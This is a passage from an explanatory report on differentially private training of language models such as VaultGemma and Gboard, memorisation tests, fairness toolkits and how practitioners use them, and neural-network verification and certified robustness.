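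Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as Gemma 2, one of its ordinary models. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1×10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, and the final error was within 1% of the forecast. The run processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the standard advice for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing without privacy is about 20.

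The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
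| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

On a seventh test, the harder ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma scored 26.5 and Gemma 3 scored 38.3. The published GPT-2 score of 39.8 is higher than Gemma 3's and is probably a mistake. Some of VaultGemma's better scores are also weak. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would do as well as VaultGemma. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), puts private training about five years behind ordinary training.

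The largest gap is in general knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked their claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but learned from the same data. GPT-2 got 39.1%, although it predates the articles and so cannot have seen them.

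Some of this loss is unavoidable. DP-SGD hides information that appears in only a few training sequences, whether it is an obscure public fact or someone's private phone number. In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or less, the model failed to learn even the facts that appeared 900 times in training. Their dataset was tiny, which increases the effect of the noise, so these numbers do not carry over to a model like VaultGemma.

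VaultGemma still appears to be the strongest language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example in September 2026, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) did the same in November. Ordinary models have kept improving, so the gap between them and VaultGemma has probably widened. Few people seem to use VaultGemma. In July 2026, Google's page for it showed 3,118 downloads in the previous month, and download counts tend to overstate use.

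### One sequence and one person

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. This makes its guarantee narrower than what people who worry about language models probably want, which is for the models never to reveal, say, their home address. Google cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. If an address occurs in only one sequence, the model will behave almost as if it had never seen it, but the protection is much weaker if the address is also in a directory, a court record and a dozen copied web pages.

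Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many training sequences contain, and say that protecting whole users is better when the data map clearly to users. Web text can't be mapped this way, because nobody can list every page that mentions a particular person.

Google also duplicated some documents when preparing the data. It sampled more often from sources it weighted more heavily, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The privacy guarantee applies to each copy separately.

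The guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once in the data. Suppose the data contain five copies of a sequence, and someone removes them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e², so removing all five can change it by up to (e²)⁵ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For the text as a whole, ε rises from 2 to 10, and δ rises from 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ to about 3.8×10⁻⁷ because each removal also multiplies the δ terms from the others. With seven copies, ε is 14 and the factor is 1.2 million.

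Google tested whether VaultGemma, which it trained with differential privacy, would reproduce its training text. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from across the training data and checked whether the model produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the test allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. All the ordinary Gemma models had reproduced some of their training text.

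*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) ran nearly the same test on different passages. It used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and whose first half has only one known continuation. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

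Both results can be correct. Most passages in a large collection are rare, and ε = 2 protects them well. The passages in the Pile test had many copies, and for those the theorem guarantees only an ε of 10 or far more. Google's test could also have missed some memorised text. If its sample was representative, finding nothing in a million passages means that the true rate is probably below three in a million. VaultGemma's data contain about 13 billion sequences, so a rate close to that limit would mean nearly 40,000 memorised sequences.

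Diwan and colleagues accept that Google's result is consistent with the guarantee, and that the guarantee never covered their attack. They had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check whether a passage was in it or count its copies. In a separate test, they sent the model 200 simple prompts for contact details and got two answers that matched real people, but they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

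A model can also correctly predict a passage that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that 24% of the ten-token Wikipedia passages apparently extracted from the model OLMo 2 were false positives. Such predictions are much less likely with 50 tokens. In one successful extraction, VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of characters whose second half nobody could work out from the first.

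It is harder to say how much differential privacy reduced the memorisation. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is closer to VaultGemma in size and reproduced 10.7%, but it was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a generally weaker model, which may have contributed to its lower memorisation.

Repeated data seem to be less of a problem in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Noor and colleagues inserted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers into such a dataset, each between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64% of the items that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the researchers recovered nothing from any of the models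 in 9,600 attempts. Clipping without noise reduced leakage from some models, but Llama fine-tuned this way revealed every item that appeared 50 times.

The theorem does not explain this success, because fifty copies at ε = 5 give a total ε of 250, which sets no meaningful limit. The evidence for protection therefore comes only from the test. The models also became much worse at their tasks. Llama's accuracy at judging how one sentence relates to another fell from 79% to 47%, when guessing would give about 33%, and Gemma 2 2B's fell from 87% to 74%. However, the batches contained only 64 examples, and larger ones would probably have reduced accuracy less.

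### Keyboards and phones

Google has used private training since 2022 in Gboard, its Android keyboard, which uses small language models to suggest the next word and to choose between possible corrections. Federated learning trains these models on what people type. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. The server clips each phone's change, combines it with thousands of others and adds noise. Clipping applies to everything a phone sends in that round, and Google restricts how often a phone can take part, so the guarantee covers a user's whole contribution.

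Standard DP-SGD requires uniform random sampling, which Google cannot do with phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a related algorithm, DP-FTRL, that does not require it.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 differentially private language models in at least 15 countries. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The models worked about as well as earlier ones without differential privacy, or significantly better than older ones that did not use neural networks. Google got ε below 1 for the Portuguese model in Brazil by having more than 12,000 phones take part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days and letting no phone contribute more than twice. In Spain, which has fewer users, Google reduced ε from 8.9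 to 5.37 and then to 3.42 as its methods improved.

Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard language model in production that learns from user data now has a differential privacy guarantee. In 2026 Google tested a new system that moves training from phones to secure hardware on its servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a trial with some of Gboard's users in which the English model's privacy loss, measured in zCDP, fell to a third of its previous level. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this means ε fell from roughly 8 to between 4 and 5. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

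Apple also uses differential privacy for its AI features, but to collect noisy statistics from people who have agreed to share analytics. It does not train its foundation models, the large general models behind these features, on users' private data. For Genmoji, which creates emoji from a description, Apple queries these people's phones to check whether a certain phrase has been used, and some of the replies are random. Apple can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people have used it.

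For e-mail summaries, Apple writes artificial messages and sends numerical representations of them to participating devices. Each device compares these with a few recent e-mails and sends back a noisy report of which one is closest. Apple then uses the messages reported most often to test or train its models. This applies the local model of differential privacy, described in the previous section, to choosing training data. Apple does not state the value of ε in its description.

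Like most known users of differential privacy, both companies have data on an enormous number of people. They also keep the part they learn with differential privacy small. Differential privacy works better with small models, but this matters less for Gboard, whose private models have to be small enough to train on a phone anyway. For proofreading, which needs a large model, Google uses small private models to select artificial text that resembles real typing, and trains the large model on that text.

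People type differently from how they write web pages, so typing data are valuable. Xu and Zhang report that private training on real typing significantly improved the models even after Google had pre-trained them on artificial conversations. Google could have used these data without differential privacy. It trained Gboard models with federated learning alone for years and had replaced the last of them by 2025. Google chose to require differential privacy, and it could do so with little loss of accuracy because so many phones take part.

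The Gboard guarantee covers only the typing data, because the models are first trained on public text without privacy protection. That is reasonable for a keyboard, but the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Developers of large chatbots have less reason to train with differential privacy. They train mostly on web text, which companies often treat as public, and they usually keep the model's parameters on their own servers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD burdens these developers with more protection than they need, because it defends against an attacker who has the parameters, while real users see only the outputs. The argument does not apply to Gboard, whose models are stored on users' phones, or to VaultGemma, which anyone can download.

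Companies that want to fine-tune a model on customer records are a more likely market. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents the free software behind VaultGemma, and Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) gives a complete procedure for using it. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to a model that completes programmers' code. But a firm with 80,000 records has an amount of data closer to that in Noor and colleagues' experiments than to Gboard's, and it may have to accept a much less accurate model.

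## Fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are much easier to try than private training because they are free and a programmer can check a finished model with a few lines of code. The best known are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn, which Microsoft Research started and an open-source community now maintains. By 2022 AIF360 offered more than 71 ways to measure bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. If developers don't use those algorithms, price cannot be the reason.

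### Competing definitions of fairness

Suppose a bank's model decides who gets a loan. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model approves an applicant, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and let A be the applicant's group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, work with two well-known definitions. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

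Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1] for every group a.

Equalized odds compares like with like. It requires the same approval rate in every group among the people who would repay, and again among the people who would not:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y] for every group a, and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 500 of the women and 300 of the men would repay. A perfect predictor approves those 800 people. It satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would not. But it approves 50% of the women and 30% of the men, so it violates demographic parity.

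The bank could equalize approval rates by approving 40% of each group. Even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would then have to refuse 100 women who would repay and lend to 100 men who would not. No other shared rate gives fewer than 200 mistakes. Between 30% and 50%, each additional woman approved who would repay means approving one more man who would default, so the total stays at 200. Outside that range, the total is higher.

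Demographic parity also lets the bank treat one group carelessly. The bank could pick 400 women by studying their finances and 400 men by lottery, and the approval rates would still match, although only about 120 of the men would repay. Demographic parity is most justified when the repayment records are suspect. If the bank charged men higher interest for years, their repayment record partly reflects the bank's conduct, and a model that satisfies equalized odds on that record would carry the effect into new decisions.

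Real predictors make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose that in both groups, a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Approved, and would repay | 400 | 240 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 100 | 140 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% |

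The model satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. It also violates predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay regardless of group. Better engineering would not remove this conflict, because when the groups repay at different rates, any useful model that approves some people who will default must violate either equalized odds or predictive parity. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their own guarantees become vacuous if a user imposes contradictory fairness definitions. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, and they cannot derive the answer from a theorem.

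### What a mitigation algorithm proves

Agarwal and colleagues designed the reductions method, which Fairlearn includes. It turns the problem of training a fair model into a series of ordinary training problems. For demographic parity, it works like this:

1. The developer sets c, the furthest that any group's approval rate may lie from the overall rate.
2. The program gives every limit a penalty weight λ. Each group has two limits, because its rate can be too high or too low, and all the weights start equal.
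3. The program turns the weights into a cost for each possible decision on each training example. If the men's approval rate is too low, refusing a man becomes more expensive and refusing a woman becomes cheaper.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a model that keeps the total cost as low as possible. This algorithm needs no information about groups or fairness.
5. The program measures how far the new model breaks each limit and raises the weights on the limits it breaks, by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the breach.
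6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 and averages the results, until neither a different model nor different weights would change the outcome by more than a small tolerance.

The training step and the weighting step pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

L = error + Σ λ × (departure from the overall rate − c), summed over all the limits.

Training lowers L, and reweighting raises it. The point where they balance gives the lowest error that the limits allow.

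The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one of them at random for each decision. If one model approves 50% of women and 30% of men, and another approves 30% and 50%, choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups a 40% approval rate. Randomising can achieve a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a single model, but an applicant could be refused a loan one day and granted it the next on the same application. A grid-search version of the method, which *FIFA* (2022) also describes, produces a single fixed model instead.

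The theorem guarantees that, on the training data, the mixture meets the limits and has the lowest possible error, apart from the small tolerance. It assumes that the learning algorithm finds the model that minimizes its objective each time, which ordinary training of a neural network does not ensure. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, points out that two groups can differ by up to twice the chosen bound. With c at 2 percentage points, one group can be 2 points above the overall rate and another 2 points below it.

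Sampling error further weakens the promise for new applicants from the same population. If a model approves exactly 40% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men in a sample, the true rates could easily differ by 4 percentage points. With only 100 men in the sample, they could differ by 10. The gap may be even larger if the program tuned the model to that same sample. The method in *FIFA* aims to make fairness carry over better from training data to new data.

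If the population changes, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the model relies heavily on income, and a factory that employs mostly men closes. If half of the men who would have qualified lose their wages, the men's approval rate falls from 40% to 20%, while the women's stays the same.

Measuring a fairness metric regularly can be more useful than having a formal guarantee, even though measurement guarantees nothing. A bank that measures its approvals every month would notice if a factory closure affected them, whereas one relying on last year's proof would not.

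### Toolkits in public code

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of both activities on GitHub. In March 2025 they searched for Python code that imports any of seven fairness toolkits and found 1,096 candidate repositories. They then read the repositories and sorted them by purpose. Replication packages, which let others rerun a paper's experiments, made up 25.1%, and teaching material and other academic code made up 23.6%. Another 10.5% were fairness tools themselves, and the researchers could not determine the purpose of 18.0%.

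Only 31 repositories, or 2.8%, applied machine learning to a practical task. Removing copies, duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code left 20.

The latest versions of these 20 projects contained 106 calls to toolkit functions. Of these, 99 measured or displayed bias and seven tried to reduce it. Two modules, one from Fairlearn and one from AIF360, accounted for 77 of the measuring calls. Only four projects contained mitigation code at any point in their history, and they usually added it one to two years after the measuring code. Developers removed two of the mitigation functions within a month.

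This is good evidence that measuring is more common than mitigating, but it does not show why. A developer who finds only a small gap has no reason to run a mitigation algorithm. Another might respond to a large gap by collecting better data, which a search for toolkit calls would miss. Commit messages seldom explained such choices, and fewer than 5% of those the researchers examined mentioned mitigation.

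The figures on lifespans are weaker. The median measuring call lasted about 620 days and the median mitigating call about 140, and Cannavale and colleagues describe the measuring code as "set-and-forget". But by the dates they list, only one of the 20 projects had a history that long, and 17 lasted less than six months. One likely explanation is that the researchers counted a call that nobody removed as lasting until the last change they analysed, so code in an abandoned project could look like long-term use.

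Some of the 20 projects also look like coursework. Two have the course code IE7374 in their names. Eight began between September and November 2024 and stopped between 9 and 17 December, as student projects do at the end of term. KServe had about 4,100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and no other project had more than two. KServe is a platform for running other people's models, so it doesn't itself make decisions about people.

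The count of 20 is therefore probably too high an estimate of serious applied work in public code, but it is certainly too low for all use, because the search missed private code, calls under a changed name and any checks that programmers wrote without a toolkit.

### How practitioners use them

Since the toolkits first appeared, practitioners have complained that the methods do not fit their work. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. They found that practitioners lacked guidance and that many research methods needed adapting to suit the teams' tasks.

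Later researchers watched practitioners work instead of asking them to recall it. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* studied 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. The participants built a model to identify Portuguese pupils who needed extra tutoring, then tried Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud.

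Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive trait, and most of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such traits. This seldom works, because other inputs can reveal the trait. For example, a bank may delete applicants' sex but keep their occupation, from which a model can often infer their sex. None of those who took this approach considered this problem.

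The toolkits also changed what people chose to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported that better, although it treats a pupil who narrowly misses the cut-off the same as one far below it. Most participants copied example code, and only one tried to reason about whether the chosen metric and traits suited the task. They had limited time and no colleagues to consult, so people may take more care at work. But 14 of 24 respondents to the accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest available solution there too.

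In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues tested whether a toolkit changes how people think about fairness. They gave 30 practitioners a task about predicting hospital readmissions. Twenty already knew a toolkit. The other ten did the task without one, took a tutorial and then did a similar task with one. Before the tutorial, they seldom thought about fairness unprompted, but afterwards they discussed unequal outcomes and ways to reduce them.

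The toolkits also gave some people false confidence. Twelve of the 30 ran every available metric without asking what it meant and accepted the model once certain numbers looked good enough. With a model like the one in the table above, they might report that it passes equalized odds and ignore its failure on the other two measures. One participant said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Six in ten newcomers took the results at face value, compared with only two in 11 of the most experienced participants, so the problem seems to be largely one of training.

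Only 20% of the participants mentioned that the population might change after training. Several did fairness work as volunteers, and participants often said that whoever had requested the model made the final decision about using it. Better software would not change either arrangement.

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase et al., 2024) surveyed 181 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to find out what leads people to adopt a fairness toolkit. It tested several possible influences, including ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support from the employer. The main ones were habit and the belief that a toolkit would improve one's work. This is some evidence against the idea that difficult software is the main obstacle. However, the researchers favoured respondents who already knew about fairness toolkits, so the survey provides little evidence about people who have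 never heard of them. Habit also does little to explain why people start using a toolkit, since they form the habit by using it.

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of testing inside one company. In mid-2024 the researchers interviewed 22 people on four projects at a South American software firm with 1,200 employees. The teams had no standard procedure. They varied the test images, created artificial data for groups with too few examples, and adjusted the models after each round. Several participants blamed deadlines for gaps in their testing, and some admitted that they had not thoroughly tested how the models would respond to large changes in the data.

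Some practitioners looked for bias using ordinary measures such as accuracy and precision. These measures can hide bias unless a team calculates them separately for each group. If a face-recognition system is right 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of its users and 95% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still above 93%.

Actual practice may be even patchier than these interviews suggest. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, warns that participants may overstate their fairness work to make a good impression, and that people who volunteer for such studies are probably more interested in fairness than their colleagues.

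### Missing data and the law

A company can't measure a gap between groups unless it knows who belongs to which group, and it often doesn't. One participant in the tutoring study noted that Swedish datasets seldom record race. A related problem at the South American firm was that project teams, including the one working on Brazilian-Portuguese sign language, often had too few examples from some groups to test a model properly on them.

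US lending is a useful test of how much these obstacles matter, because lenders have had to check their models for discrimination for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every participant from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. The main reason for these teams was regular inspection by regulators, and one participant said the firm would not do fair-lending reviews without the legal risk.

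Except in mortgage lending, even these lenders usually lack data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses with a statistical method that regulators have accepted. They have no comparable method for most other traits, such as disability. Errors in the estimates can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates would be 48% and 42%, so a 10-point gap would look like a 6-point gap. A theorem about groups in the data would then apply to the estimated groups, not the real ones.

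The law creates a second difficulty because it forbids both "disparate treatment", basing a decision on a trait such as race, and "disparate impact", causing unequal results without a sufficient business reason. Many lenders conclude that they must not use data on race or sex at any stage of building a model, even to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading, but it still influences what lenders do.

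A cautious lender's lawyers will object to using people's demographic group even in training, which rules out most of the fairness algorithms that come with proofs. The reductions method, for example, needs the group of every person in the training data. It does not use an applicant's group when it makes a decision, which Agarwal and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that adjust a finished model's outputs. Most of the participants reported using "drop-one" analysis instead, in which they remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check whether the gap between groups shrinks. This has no formal guarantee, and several participants said that it no longer works for complex models. A model with hundreds of overlapping inputs can usually reconstruct a removed input from the others.

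Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. One engineer said that colleagues whose model had failed the test had to change it but were not allowed to see the analysis. Another firm let its developers run an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because enough of them could indirectly reveal the group data.

A few lenders go further and train up to thousands of candidate models without group data, then use those data only to choose the fairest model whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Their lawyers accepted this because the group data never influence the training of any single model. The lenders still rely on measured fairness, and a model chosen from so many candidates will probably look fairer on the test data than it is on new applicants.

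Loss of performance remains an obstacle even where the law requires the work. Many participants said their firms would accept almost none in exchange for a smaller gap, and a former regulator recalled several companies that would accept none at all. Upstart's refusal of its monitor's alternative model was therefore typical of the industry. Some participants thought this standard inconsistent, because the same firms tolerate a larger decline as a model ages before retraining. Firms may be stricter about fairness because a manager has to answer for choosing a fairer, slightly less accurate model, while nobody has to approve a gradual decline.

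### Language models

The standard fairness metrics require a fixed set of possible decisions, a group for each person and, for equalized odds, a correct answer. A loan model chooses from a fixed set of decisions, and the lender's records may include each applicant's group and the correct answer. A chatbot that explains mortgages to customers has no approval rate to calculate, because its replies are open-ended. The customer's group may also be unknown, and two different replies can both be correct.

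The reductions method fits even less well, because Agarwal and colleagues designed it for yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two possible answers, such as sorting applications into several risk bands. This is an improvement for ordinary classifiers, but the answers must still come from a fixed list.

Developers can use the older tools when a language model makes a familiar kind of decision, such as whether to accept or reject a job application. The company can record the decisions and compare acceptance rates for men and women, as it would for any other model. The result would apply only to screening applications, because the same language model could treat the two groups equally there and still give them different advice about what salary to ask for.

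De Souza Santos and colleagues studied four projects, one of which used language models in education. Participants across the projects complained that models invented answers or behaved unpredictably, which made it hard to tell whether a bad reply reflected bias or was just a mistake. To separate the two, a team could send the model many pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the writer's name and compare the replies, though someone would still have to define what counts as a worse reply.

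## Verifying neural networks and certifying their robustness

Neural-network verification also starts with someone defining a bad output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in a given region can produce one. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, but even in aviation, where a wrong output can kill people, the published examples of their use are studies and prototypes.

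### What a verifier does

A verification query consists of an input region and an output property. For an image classifier, the region might be every image that differs from a certain photo of a stop sign by at most two brightness levels (out of 255) at each pixel, and the property might be that "stop sign" gets the highest score. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for that region.

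To cover the whole region at once, verifiers calculate with ranges. Most networks alternate between two kinds of step. A linear step multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. A simple function, often ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 3 lies between 1 and 5, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation carries such ranges from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u:

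lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An output is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and those with negative weights are at their highest.

These ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be too wide. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put y between 0 and 2. But the two terms cannot both be positive, so the true range of y is 0 to 1. A verifier that relied on interval bounds could not prove the true claim that y stays below 1.5.

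The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and y again lies between 0 and 1. These cases cover every input, so the proof succeeds. Branch and bound repeats this splitting wherever the bounds are too wide, until the verifier has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

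The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Suppose a larger network adds up n copies of the tiny one, each with its own input. Its output never exceeds n, but interval bounds only show that it is at most 2n. Fixing the sign of one input lowers that bound by 1, so to prove that the output stays below n + 0.5, the verifier has to fix all n signs. It must therefore check 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about a billion for 30. Cleverer methods handle this network easily. But the Reluplex paper, which introduced an early verifier, proved that the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

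CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, which is its true maximum, without any splitting. Unlike interval bounds, linear bounds preserve the information that both terms depend on the same x. The lines still leave small gaps, which add up in deeper networks, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting.

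A verifier that never splits is faster but often fails to reach an answer. Maleki and Adibi (2026), *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits, for which at most 48% of the test images could be robust. A fast verifier proved robustness for 14% of the images. A slower one took 156 minutes and proved it for 22%. Using the slower one only where the fast one had failed took 72 minutes and raised the total to 36%. A low percentage of images proved robust can therefore mean that the network is fragile, that the verifier is weak, or both.

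### Training a network that is easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each training image, while certified training reduces the worst error that the bounds allow anywhere in a region around the image, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the bounds tight.

This lowers accuracy a lot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six networks trained with recent methods, and the table shows four of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photos of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet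 has 200 kinds.

| Images and network | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Good ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants proof that a classifier withstands changes of two brightness levels loses more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and still gets no proof for a third of the images. For changes of eight levels, the loss is nearly 40 points.

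Certified training makes proofs easier, but they can still take a long time. Across all six networks, the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those images alone took about 35 days of running time. The unresolved images also make the networks hard to compare. The wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every unresolved image were robust, its score would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard one.

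Even a high certified accuracy describes only the test images. A deployed camera takes new pictures, and proofs about the regions around the test images do not cover them. To get a guarantee in deployment, the operator has to run the verifier on every new image or prove a property for all the inputs the system could receive.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is designed to certify each new input as it arrives. It works with any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. To classify an image, the system classifies many copies of it, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot change much.

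If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half, the answer stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, a 90% share of the votes gives a radius of 0.64, and a 61% share gives about 0.14. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The guarantee applies to the noisy voting procedure and not to the original network.

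The system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and a good estimate takes many copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran the network 2,000 times for each photo from ImageNet, a standard collection. A network that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 20 seconds to process 2,000 copies one at a time, which is far too slow for a car.

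At a radius of 0.14, the method certified 70% of the predictions, but only 56% of all predictions were both certified and correct, so the network was provably stable but wrong on about 14% of the photos. The radius is also small. It measures the total length of the change across all 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet photo. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The same change concentrated in a single number alters it by about 36 levels.

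Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a certificate that takes less computation, with 51 runs per image in total, including one for the certification itself. It certifies 56% of predictions instead of 70%, and its guarantee holds only on average. Over many future images, at most 5% may be certified even though an attacker has changed the prediction. The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable before any attack. This certificate is much more practical, but it no longer gives operators a guarantee for a particular image.

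### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers since 2020, provides the best record of progress. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by a group of universities, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

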